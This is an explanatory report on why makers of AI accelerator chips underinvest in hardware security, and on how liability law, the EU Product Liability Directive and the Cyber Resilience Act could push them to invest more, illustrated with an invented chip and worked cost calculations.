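# Liability, regulation and security certification as drivers of hardware security in AI chips

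## Why chip makers underinvest in security, and what outside pressure is meant to change

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. The term covers both the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres and the small neural processors in phones and cameras. Like other chips, an accelerator can contain circuits dedicated to security that check the chip's software, encrypt its memory, or prove to a remote user what the chip is running. These circuits take up silicon and engineering time, and some slow the chip down. Buyers mostly cannot tell whether these circuits work, and when they fail, someone other than the maker usually bears the loss. Makers therefore tend to build less protection than the people who depend on their chips would want. Liability, regulation, procurement rules and certification are the main outside pressures that could change this.

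### What the security features do

The other features all depend on the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds keys and checks firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines one example, NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on each chip during manufacture, and only a dedicated security processor can read the key.

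Secure boot uses the root of trust to verify firmware at start-up. On the H100, a small processor starts first, checks NVIDIA's digital signature on the firmware for the processor that manages the rest of the GPU, and launches that firmware only if the signature is valid. This should prevent the chip from running firmware that an intruder has altered.

Memory encryption scrambles data before it leaves for memory and unscrambles it when it returns, so that someone who taps the wires cannot read it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off area for running a program on a machine whose owner the user does not trust. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) defines it by three properties: the host's operating system never holds the encryption keys, the hardware detects tampering with memory, and the chip can attest, which means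 signing a statement about its identity and the firmware it is running. A hospital, for example, can check that signature before it sends any patient records. However, Gu and colleagues explain that on the H100, code and data are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory during a computation, and the threat model excludes attackers who can open the package and probe inside.

Two further kinds of attack target the circuits directly. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures the chip's power draw, timing or similar behavior while it works, and uses the measurements to work out the secret key. In a fault-injection attack, the attacker disturbs the chip as it checks a signature, for example with a brief dip in voltage, so that the check goes wrong. Resistance to either attack is a matter of degree. At a 2024 meeting at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the testing firm PQShield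 described tests that estimate how many side-channel recordings an attacker would need to recover a key (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*).

If a chip's root of trust is compromised, the protections that depend on it fail too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind an AMD server processor's attestation key. An attacker with such a secret can forge the chip's signed statements, and a remote customer has no good way to detect the forgery.

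### What an attacker wants from an AI chip

The most valuable thing on an accelerator is often the model. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. The research organisation RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company. Irregular, a security firm that helped write RAND's study, lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and five levels of security against increasingly skilled attackers in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The Greek outlet Newsit, in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, relayed a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third level, which is enough to repel ordinary attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. The levels rate all of a company's defences, not only its chips.

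User data is also a target. Asad and Grunseid point out that an operator with enough privileges on an ordinary rented machine can read the prompts and the generated text as well as the model weights.

Some attackers want control of the computer itself. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unprivileged program on an NVIDIA workstation card and used Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory cells by rapidly accessing neighbouring ones. This let them steal another program's secret keys, leak a language model's weights, cut the accuracy of other models to zero and take full control of the host computer. The card's memory error correction was switched off. Nobody had by then demonstrated Rowhammer on the stacked memory that data-centre GPUs use, so the result can't be assumed to apply to the largest AI chips.

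### An invented chip for worked cases

The example accelerator is an invented data-centre chip. It has secure boot, encrypted memory, attestation and a root of trust with a unique key in fuses. Nobody knows how well it resists side-channel and fault-injection attacks until somebody tests it.

The chip's maker designs it but owns no factory, and sells 50,000 a year at $30,000 each in the United States and the European Union. The customers are two cloud companies that rent it out by the hour, an AI developer that loads its own weights onto it, and a hospital group that buys it inside finished servers. The security features add $600 to the cost of each chip, or $30 million a year, and slow models by 2%.

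The dollar figures are made up, but the slowdown is realistic. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of about 1–3% when a well-configured NVIDIA B200 system ran models under protection. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10–13%, and badly configured software slowed by 30–40%.

### Why the market pays for too little security

The economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market explains one half of the underinvestment problem. Buyers cannot tell a sound car from a defective one (a "lemon"), so they offer a price between what the two are worth. Owners of sound cars will not sell at that price, and the market fills with lemons. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2020) applies this "market for lemons" argument to chips, which are so complex that an average customer cannot judge their security.

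Suppose the protection on the example accelerator costs $600 to build and is worth $1,000 to a buyer, so building it creates $400 of value. Now suppose that every chip on the market is advertised as protected, but only half have working protection. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $500 extra for any of them, so the maker of a protected chip loses at least $100 on each sale. Even if nine chips in ten had working protection and the premium rose to $900, a maker that quietly dropped the feature would still collect the $900 and save the $600.

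Speed, by contrast, shows up in every benchmark. Hastings (2023), in *The Economics of Hardware Security*, reports experiments in which the average user valued a 10% loss of performance at about two dollars a day. Professional operators seem to reason similarly. NVIDIA recommends error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer on its GPUs, but on cards like the one in *GPUBreach* it reduces speed by up to 10% and memory by about 6%. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers left it off by default. Even switching it on is no longer enough, because some of the *GPUBreach* researchers later bypassed it on the same model of card (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *GPUThor*).

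Intel made a similar trade with memory encryption in server processors, giving up some safeguards to protect more memory. Its earlier design for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. In the server version, identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited that repetition with a device that hobbyists can build from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They extracted Intel attestation keys, then passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running work with no protection. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix requires new hardware, though a guarded data centre makes such an attack harder.

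Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. That position is defensible for a server behind a locked door, but much weaker for a customer who wanted the feature to avoid having to trust the operator. A buyer who compares specification sheets will see the terabyte figure and may never read the scope statement.

This argument is weaker for AI accelerators, whose buyers are few, rich and expert, unlike someone choosing a used car. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fundamental Changes In Economics Of Chip Security* describes companies that now design chips for their own systems and treat security as a key concern, and leading AI chips already carry real protection. But even a large customer that can insist on a feature has little means of checking it when the design is secret. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to piece together the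 H100's protections from patents, talks and intercepted messages, and still could not establish for certain which of two processors on the chip handles attestation.

Better information would also leave the other half of the problem unsolved, because much of the harm falls on people outside the sale, a cost economists call an externality. If a thief copies a model from a rented accelerator, the AI developer loses its investment, and the thief can use the model without the developer's safeguards to attack people who never bought a chip. Suppose a stronger defence costs $1,500 per chip and prevents $1,000 of expected loss to the buyer and $2,000 to everyone else. The defence is worth building, but even a perfectly informed buyer would refuse to pay for it. The realisation that many security failures come from wrong incentives rather than technical errors dates to about 2000, according to *Economics*,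 a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*.

Competition can make underinvestment worse. Hastings describes makers of central processors as facing a prisoner's dilemma over Spectre, a 2018 attack that exploits the guesses processors make to run faster. All of them would gain if all accepted a slower, safer design, but any one that did so alone would lose sales. Competition favored a fix for Meltdown, which became public at the same time. Meltdown affected Intel but not its main rival AMD, the press covered it heavily, and Intel announced chips with a fix before the end of the year. So the market can correct a flaw when customers know about it and can buy from a rival. Those conditions are uncommon for hardware flaws, and the publicity came only after Intel had sold the affected chips.

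### The supply chain

No single company makes a finished AI server. The maker of the example accelerator writes most of the design but licenses ready-made blocks (IP) from specialist suppliers, and one of those blocks may be the root of trust. A foundry manufactures the silicon, and a packaging firm joins it to memory from another company. Someone must test the chip and load its keys. A server builder then adds boards and more firmware, and a cloud company installs the machine before a user runs anything on it. At the NIST workshop, Matthew Areno of Intel divided the chip's part of this path into seven stages: concept, development, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning and deployment. He conceded that the industry has no standard way to describe them.

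An error or malicious change at any stage can undo careful work at the others, and each company can hope that another will pay for the repair. Rowhammer is the standard example, because the defence could go in the operating system, the memory controller or the memory chip, which different companies make. Hastings credits JEDEC, the trade body that sets memory standards, with breaking the deadlock, in part because large memory buyers sit on its committees alongside the sellers. JEDEC's first remedy, in 2014, proved too weak, and the attacks on graphics cards in 2025 and 2026 got past defences inside the memory chips.

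Customers have not pushed hard for better security. Jeremy Muldavin, who spoke for an automotive standards committee at the workshop, saw "very little market preference for an assured supply". Other participants said that staff who find a weakness struggle to convince senior managers that fixing it is worth the cost, because nobody can reliably estimate the return.

### Four outside pressures

Liability makes a company pay for harm its product has caused, without prescribing a design. Courts need a standard for what a careful maker would have done, and they can take it from laws, purchase contracts and certificates.

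Regulation sets requirements that a product must meet before it goes on sale, whether or not anyone is ever harmed. Legislators often take the technical details from existing standards, and a breach of the rules can later support a claim for damages.

In procurement, a government or large cloud company makes certain security features a condition of its purchase contracts, and only sellers who want that customer need to comply. Because chip makers rarely design a separate chip for one buyer, the features may reach other customers too, and regulators can see that the requirement was feasible.

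In certification, an independent laboratory checks a maker's claims under a scheme such as Common Criteria, the international standard for security evaluation, or PSA Certified, which covers the root of trust in chips for connected devices. This helps with the lemons problem, but certification is voluntary by itself, so the pressure on makers to certify comes mostly from laws, contracts and courts.

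Governments can also reward chip makers for adding security features. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes exempting chips from new export restrictions if they have specified security and governance features. It also warns that makers do not typically design the commercial versions of such features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

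Experts disagree about which kind of outside pressure to use. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware Security Set To Grow Quickly*, the industry executive Andreas Kuehlmann calls regulations and standards the strongest pressure for better security. His example is the car industry, where chip makers ignored security until the market required certification. Hastings argues that outsiders understand the hardware too poorly to dictate its design, so makers should choose their own defences and be held liable for the results. A weakness of liability is that an attack like Spectre leaves almost no trace, so victims may never learn that they have a claim.

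## Working out who can be made to pay when a chip's security fails

When an attacker breaks a chip's security, the loss first falls on whoever was using the chip. Suppose an intruder uses fault injection to extract the key from an accelerator's root of trust, then copies an AI developer's model from the rented server containing the accelerator. The developer loses perhaps $200 million. It can try to recover this from the chip's maker under a contract, or by suing for negligence, product liability or misleading buyers. In the United States, buyers' claims over processor flaws have mostly failed. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to make claims easier, but only for private individuals, who rarely buy AI accelerators.

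### Contract and indemnity

A contract claim requires a promise, a breach of it and a loss that the breach caused. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, so contract is the natural route for a business that bargained for security. But normally only a party to the contract can sue on it, a requirement lawyers call privity. The cloud companies that bought the example accelerator can therefore sue its maker, but the AI developer that rents from them has a contract only with its cloud company.

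The contract can still limit what a direct buyer recovers. US commercial law generally lets a seller disclaim the warranties that the law would otherwise add to a sale, limit the remedy to repair or replacement, and exclude knock-on losses such as lost profits. Under such terms, a chip maker might owe a cloud company a new $30,000 chip and nothing for the stolen model. A powerful buyer can instead demand an indemnity, which is a promise to cover specified losses, such as whatever the buyer has to pay its own customers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Requirements And Penalties Grow For Chipmakers*, Nandan Nayampally of the chip-design company Baya Systems expects the spread of security patches for hardware to increase liability and indemnity in most contracts.

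Unless the seller disclaims it, the law adds an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise of minimum quality. Buyers of Intel processors claimed breach of this warranty in *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (N.D. Cal. 2024) over Downfall, a flaw that let attackers read data left behind inside the processor. The two plaintiffs who brought the warranty claim had bought from retailers, not from Intel, so Judge Haywood Gilliam dismissed the claim for lack of privity. He also doubted that the chips lacked even basic fitness for ordinary use.

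Estonia had a better contract, and a specific, checkable promise in it got the state some money without proof that anyone had misused an identity card. In 2017 researchers found a weakness in how the Infineon chips in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards generated keys, and the state had to suspend and update the cards' certificates. Estonia had bought the cards from Gemalto, so it pursued Gemalto, not the chip maker. In 2018 its Police and Border Guard Board sued for €152 million, arguing that Gemalto had generated some private keys outside the chip although the contract required it to generate them inside. The two sides settled in 2021 for €2.2 million, about 1.4% of the claim.

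### Negligence and the Hand formula

A negligence claim needs no contract. Under California law, the claimant must show that the maker owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage.

The best-known test for a breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, struck a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep an attendant on the barge depended on the burden of that precaution (B), the probability that the barge would break away (P) and the loss if it did (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

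B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose the maker of the example accelerator is considering a sensor that costs $20 a chip and detects the voltage dips of a fault-injection attack. Its engineers estimate a 2% chance that, over the life of the chips made in one year, somebody will use such an attack to steal a $200 million model. The sensor would cut that chance to 0.5%.

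B = $20 × 50,000 chips = $1 million

P × L = (2% − 0.5%) × $200 million = $3 million

The sensor costs less than the loss it prevents, so leaving it out would be negligent. But B has to include every cost. If the sensor also slowed the chip by 0.5%, buyers would lose about $150 of value per chip, B would rise to $8.5 million, and the maker could reasonably leave it out.

Makers often compare the cost of security with the price of the chip instead. Erik Wood of Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that buyers of devices selling at $2 or $3 will accept security costs of about 5%, or 10 to 15 cents. For an example accelerator priced at $30,000, 5% would be $1,500. Neither figure is enough to answer Hand's question, because a 15-cent chip feature may protect something worth millions.

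Nobody knows P for a new chip, which is the harder problem. But the two sides can calculate the break-even point, B ÷ L, which is $1 million ÷ $200 million, or 0.5 percentage points. They then need to argue only about whether the sensor lowers the risk by more than that. If credible estimates run from 0.1 to 5 points, the expected saving runs from $200,000 to $10 million, and each side can find an expert to support it. A court that thought the two extremes equally likely could use their average, 2.55 points, which gives an expected saving of $5.1 million. That exceeds the sensor's $1 million cost, so the maker should have fitted it. Not knowing P therefore doesn't by itself excuse a maker, because even a modest chance that P is high can justify a cheap precaution.

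L is uncertain too. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a report from the Atlantic Council, cites studies that put the median cost of a cyber incident between $50,000 and $250,000, but the mean between $400,000 and $7 million. A few very large losses pull up the mean. A maker that plans for the typical incident will leave out precautions that those rare losses would justify.

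P, the probability of harm, can also change after the design is finished. Once a laboratory publishes a cheap attack, reasonable care may require a precaution in this year's chips that was optional in last year's.

Even a maker that loses this argument can pay nothing, because the economic-loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without physical injury or damage to other property. Copying a model injures nobody and leaves the original intact, so a court would probably treat the developer's $200 million loss as purely financial. The plaintiffs in *Smith* tried to avoid the rule by arguing that the flawed processors ran longer and hotter, which drained laptop batteries and wore out nearby components. Gilliam replied that a processor is too closely tied to the computer for the rest of the machine to count as separate property.

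The rule also weakens the incentive that the Hand formula should create. If only $5 million of the $200 million were injury or property damage, the sensor would save the maker 1.5% of $5 million, or $75,000, in expected damages. A maker that considered only its own costs would not spend $1 million on the sensor to save $75,000.

The maker can also argue that a criminal attacker caused the harm. US courts often reject that defence when the crime was foreseeable, but the claimant still has to win the point. DFRLab asks whether it is fair to hold a maker equally responsible for a break-in by a well-funded state and one by ordinary criminals. Under the Hand formula, the answer depends partly on whether the precaution would have worked against that attacker. A $20 sensor that would not have stopped the state's attackers would not have lowered P, the probability of harm, for that attack.

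Under strict product liability in the US, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The economic-loss rule also applies to these claims, however, and lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product. DFRLab reviewed 123 writings on software liability, published between 1967 and 2023, and found little agreement on whether negligence or product liability is the better basis for claims.

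### The suits over Spectre and Meltdown

Buyers whose computers had not been attacked argued instead that they had paid too much. After Spectre and Meltdown became public in 2018, they sued Intel, AMD and Apple, mostly under California's consumer protection laws. Their main complaint against Intel was that it had failed to disclose the flaws.

A seller's silence about a defect is unlawful only if the seller had a duty to disclose it. Federal courts applying California law find such a duty only when the missing fact matters to buyers, the defect is central to the product's function, and a further factor is present, such as the seller's exclusive knowledge or active concealment. The claim against Intel failed on the second requirement in *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023). The Ninth Circuit accepted that buyers might well care about security,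 but it found that the flaws were not central because the processors had never stopped working as the "brains" of the computers. Intel therefore had no duty to disclose them.

The plaintiffs also argued that from September 2017 Intel unfairly kept selling processors it knew were flawed. According to Inside Privacy's *Court Dismisses Class Claims Related to Cyber Vulnerability Embargo*, a narrowed set of claims survived three rounds of motions to dismiss before the trial court rejected them. Inside Privacy warned that letting them proceed could expose companies to liability for working on a fix before telling the public. That concern is reasonable, since early publication can help attackers, but it does not justify letting a company keep selling the product at full price in the meantime.

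The Ninth Circuit treated this as the failed non-disclosure argument in another form. It also found no plausible case that the slowdown from Intel's patches outweighed the protection they gave. It cited its earlier ruling for AMD, in which the judges gave little weight to the theoretical risk of a flaw that nobody had successfully exploited. Trial judges dismissed the suits against all three companies with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not refile them. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissals for AMD in 2020 and for Apple and Intel in 2023, and the plaintiffs recovered nothing.

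The plaintiffs in *Smith* had a stronger case. They bought their processors after 2018 and alleged that researchers had warned Intel in the summer of 2018 about the instructions that Downfall later exploited. They also said that Intel's fix slowed some tasks by up to 50%, and they cited their own consumer research, in which an affected processor lost 85% of its value. Gilliam called the non-disclosure claim a close call, but he dismissed it too because the processors still worked.

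He let the plaintiffs try again, and they added a claim that Intel's public statements had misled them. This required proof that they had relied on those statements when they bought. Courthouse News' *Intel ducks class action false advertising claims over slow CPUs* (2025) reports that Gilliam found only a "tenuous, speculative connection" between the statements and the purchases, and dismissed the nationwide claims for good. Claims under the laws of Oregon, Kansas, Illinois and Minnesota survived only because Intel had not argued properly against them.

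A claim over an AI accelerator might turn out differently. The maker advertises encrypted memory and attestation as reasons to buy, and a hospital group that chose the example accelerator for those features may have emails showing this. The hospital group could also argue that keeping data secret from the machine's operator is central to what it bought, a point that the decisions on Intel's general-purpose processors do not settle. But a business often cannot use consumer protection laws, and its contract may state that it did not rely on anything outside the written terms.

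### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It keeps liability without fault, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. It also expressly makes software a product, which the old rules did not. This covers firmware and AI systems, whether the buyer receives them on a device or uses them over a network. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

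An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of the finished product and from the manufacturer of a component that made it defective. For a hospital's AI server, these would be the server builder and the maker of the example accelerator. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable. A company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer too, so the law may cover a cloud company that designs accelerators for its own European data centres, even if it never sells them.

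A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account, and a vulnerability can itself be the defect. A better product or a later update does not by itself prove that an older product is defective. An otherwise defective product remains defective even if it carries a warning. If a maker declares physical attacks out of scope, as Intel does, that may affect what people can expect of its chip, but it doesn't by itself decide whether the chip is defective. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, which matters for chips because a hardware flaw tends to affect every chip of a design.

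The Directive's limits on damage matter most for AI chips. Only individuals, not companies, have the right to compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes.

| Result of an attack on an example accelerator | Claim under the Directive |
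|---|---|
| An intruder alters a diagnostic model and a patient comes to harm | Yes, including for medically recognised psychological harm |
| An intruder deletes a private customer's photographs | Yes, unless the customer can restore them at no cost |
| Patients' records leak | Not for the leak alone, though data protection law may give a claim |
| A thief copies the AI developer's model | No, because a company has suffered a purely financial loss |
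| An intruder destroys the hospital group's research data | No, because the claimant is a company and the data are professional |

So under these rules, the example accelerator's direct customers cannot claim for their own losses. An insurer that has paid an injured patient may be able to take over the patient's claim, which is one way a company can get money from the maker.

The evidence rules are a large change for people who can claim. The European Parliament and Council left the burden of proof on the claimant, but once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the defendant to compile what it knows into new documents and to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.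 For a chip maker, the relevant evidence could include side-channel test results or the minutes of a meeting where the company decided against a $20 sensor.

The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. It must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. In technically complex cases, the court must also presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely and would face excessive difficulty proving it, even after disclosure. A patient who would otherwise have to explain how an attacker manipulated a root of trust could well qualify. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

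The maker owes the victim the same compensation even if an attacker contributed to the harm. That compensation can be reduced if the victim was also at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update. The maker cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract.

A maker can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use this defence if the cause was software under its control or a lack of updates needed for safety, and it keeps control for as long as it is able to supply updates. A maker that supplied the fix is not responsible if the owner failed to install it. The defence would also fail for many hardware attacks, because a flaw in the circuits already existed at the time of sale.

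The development-risk defence is more promising for the maker, which must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The maker's own knowledge is irrelevant. The relevant time can include the period when the maker still controls the product, so a company that updates its firmware for years may be liable for attacks that researchers published after the sale. Member states can remove the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue not to allow it.

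Victims have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

The new rules apply to products that enter the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December" in May. An accelerator that entered the market in November stays under the 1985 rules, even if an identical one enters after the cutoff. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years.

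Member states had to write the Directive into national law by the same date, and many were late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and twelve without. Germany published its law on 27 October. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government had said it would meet the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

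National laws will also differ somewhat. Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows that. The United Kingdom is considering a change similar to the Directive. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a consultation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, on treating software and AI systems as products. The Commission's final report is due in late 2027.

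### Liability among chiplet suppliers

Many large chips are now packages of chiplets, small pieces of silicon that different companies may design and make. Suppose the example accelerator combines the maker's computing chiplets with bought-in memory and a $50 root-of-trust chiplet from a small supplier. An attacker breaks the root of trust and tampers with a hospital's diagnostic model, causing $10 million in injuries to patients.

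Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that customers first blame the seller of the whole system. The seller then looks inside the package for the vulnerable component and for somebody who is liable for it. Borza expects companies to "pass the buck", and the technical evidence may allow them to. The cause could be a design error, a bad wafer, or a weakness that appeared only as the silicon aged, which is a particular risk in AI data centres because they run their chips so hard. If the fault came from ageing, the suppliers could argue that the defect arose after the sale, and the patients could answer that the chip was prone to fail from the start.

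Under the Directive, the patients do not have to wait for the answer, because liability is joint and several. They can demand the full $10 million from any liable company, whether the server builder, the accelerator's maker or the chiplet supplier. They still need evidence that the system was defective, and much of it may be in a supplier's files. Germany has gone further than the Directive on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order third parties, including suppliers, to disclose evidence even if they are not being sued. A third party can refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and its failure to disclose does not create a presumption of defect.

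The company that pays can then seek repayment from the others under national law and their contracts. Those contracts can still limit liability, because the ban on such limits protects only the victim. If the accelerator's maker pays the $10 million, and its contract limits the chiplet supplier's liability to one year's purchases, it can recover at most $50 × 50,000, or $2.5 million. The maker bears the other $7.5 million, or the whole sum if the supplier goes bankrupt. A small company that supplies only software can agree with the manufacturer in advance that it will repay nothing.

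A component supplier is also not liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. If the accelerator's maker had told the supplier to switch off a voltage sensor to save power, the supplier could use that instruction as a defence even against the patients' claims. Both companies therefore have good reason to record who decided what.

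Claims move along the chain in the opposite direction for the AI developer with the stolen model. It has no claim under the Directive, so it must first claim against its cloud company. If that contract limits damages to a year's fees of, say, $5 million, the developer bears the other $195 million of its loss. The cloud company can try to recover its $5 million from the accelerator's maker, but the maker's terms may offer only a replacement chip, and the supplier whose root of trust failed may never receive a claim.

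## Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act when selling an AI chip in the EU

Liability rarely compensates the businesses that buy AI chips, so rules that apply before anything goes wrong matter more to them. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), sets security requirements for most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Its main obligations start on 11 December 2027. A maker has to work out whether the CRA covers its chip, which class the chip is in, which requirements it must meet, and who has to check it. Some of the answers are uncertain for AI chips because the EU's list of chip categories mentions neither GPUs nor AI accelerators and the relevant technical standards are unfinished.

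### Whether the CRA covers the chip

According to Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?*, the CRA applies to "products with digital elements" that meet two conditions. The product's intended or reasonably foreseeable use must include a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network, and a company must supply it on the EU market as part of a commercial activity.

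The example accelerator meets both conditions because it exchanges data with the server around it and its maker sells it in the EU. The Act applies even though the chip is only a component. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* lists integrated circuits among the covered products and notes that the maker need not be established in the EU.

The CRA probably does not cover a cloud company that designs accelerators only for its own data centres, because the company rents out computing time and never supplies the chip, and a separate EU directive governs the security of cloud services. The Product Liability Directive may still treat the company as a manufacturer. The gap in the CRA's coverage could be large, because several of the biggest cloud companies design their own AI chips.

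The CRA also exempts medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and products developed exclusively for defence or national security. A hospital's diagnostic machine may therefore be exempt, but a general-purpose accelerator that the manufacturer buys to put in it is not.

The requirements apply to each unit when it enters the market, so even if the example accelerator went on sale in 2026, every unit that enters the EU market from 11 December 2027 must comply. According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, units that entered earlier are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them. Those units are still subject to the duty to report attacks, which has covered old and new products since 11 September 2026.

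### Which class the chip is in

Most products are in a default class, and their makers can assess them without outside help. The CRA requires stricter checks for "important" products, which it divides into Class I and Class II, and for "critical" products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes each category. For some chips, the class depends on the AVA_VAN level, which rates from 1 to 5 how strong an attacker the Common Criteria vulnerability analysis considered.

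| Class | Chips | Level of protection the chip is designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Chips that fit none of the categories below | No threshold |
| Important, Class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers, ASICs and FPGAs with security-related functionalities | No threshold |
| Important, Class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | AVA_VAN 2 or 3 |
| Critical | Secure elements, such as the chips in payment cards | AVA_VAN 4 or higher |

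In these descriptions, a microprocessor carries out "central processing functions" and relies on external memory, while a microcontroller has built-in memory. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip wholly or partly custom-designed for a specific function or application. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure.

The example accelerator best fits the ASIC description because its function is to do the arithmetic of AI models and it needs a separate host processor to run the server. But there is some argument for calling it a microprocessor, since customers write their own programs for it. That argument is stronger for a GPU that also handles graphics and scientific simulation than for a chip that can only run neural networks.

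Class I also requires that the chip's security functions "aim to secure other products, networks or services beyond" the chip. Secure boot that checks only the accelerator's own firmware might not meet this condition, but attestation and encrypted memory probably do, because the maker sells them as protection for customers' models and for the cloud services that run on the chip. An accelerator without those two features could arguably stay in the default class.

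So the example accelerator is most likely a Class I ASIC, though this is a reading of the descriptions and not an official ruling. In July 2026 the Commission issued CRA guidance with 67 practical examples, but chip classification is not among the main topics listed in the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding, but authorities are expected to look to it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A maker should check the guidance for a comparable product and keep a written record of why it chose a class.

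If the maker redesigned the example accelerator to resist tampering at AVA_VAN level 3, the chip would move up to Class II as a microprocessor but stay in Class I as an ASIC. This is because Class II has no category for tamper-resistant ASICs, and the European Commission defines secure elements as microcontrollers or microprocessors.

### Why a secure enclave does not make the whole chip critical

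A product's class depends on its core functionality, which is roughly what the product as a whole is for. The European Commission gives the example of a news app with a built-in browser. Browsers are in Class I, but the app's core functionality is not browsing, so the app does not have to go through the procedure for browsers. Likewise, a smartphone contains an operating system and often a password manager, but it is generally not classified as either.

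The same reasoning applies to a secure enclave, a walled-off part of a chip that protects keys. Suppose the example accelerator's root of trust is an enclave designed for AVA_VAN level 4. The accelerator would still not be a critical product, because it is the product on sale and its core functionality is running AI models. This holds even though the description of secure elements includes ones built into a larger chip.

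If a supplier sells the root of trust separately, like the $50 chiplet in the earlier example, it is a product in its own right and its core functionality is security. It could then be a critical product while the accelerator that contains it is in Class I.

Ordinary servers are not on the list, so under the same rule a builder that puts Class I accelerators into a server can normally do its own assessment of the server, although the whole machine must meet the requirements. A company that sold its accelerators only inside its own finished servers might never have to follow the Class I procedure for the chip. Adding functions to a listed product does not avoid the procedure in the same way, because an operating system that comes with a calculator is still classed as an operating system.

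### What the chip has to do

Annex I of the CRA sets essential requirements for the product's properties and for how the maker handles vulnerabilities after the sale. The vulnerability-handling requirements apply to every covered product. The maker uses a risk assessment to decide which of the product requirements are relevant, based on the product's intended purpose, foreseeable uses, conditions of use and expected lifetime. Cloud companies rent out the example accelerator by the hour, so its maker has to consider attackers who rent it.

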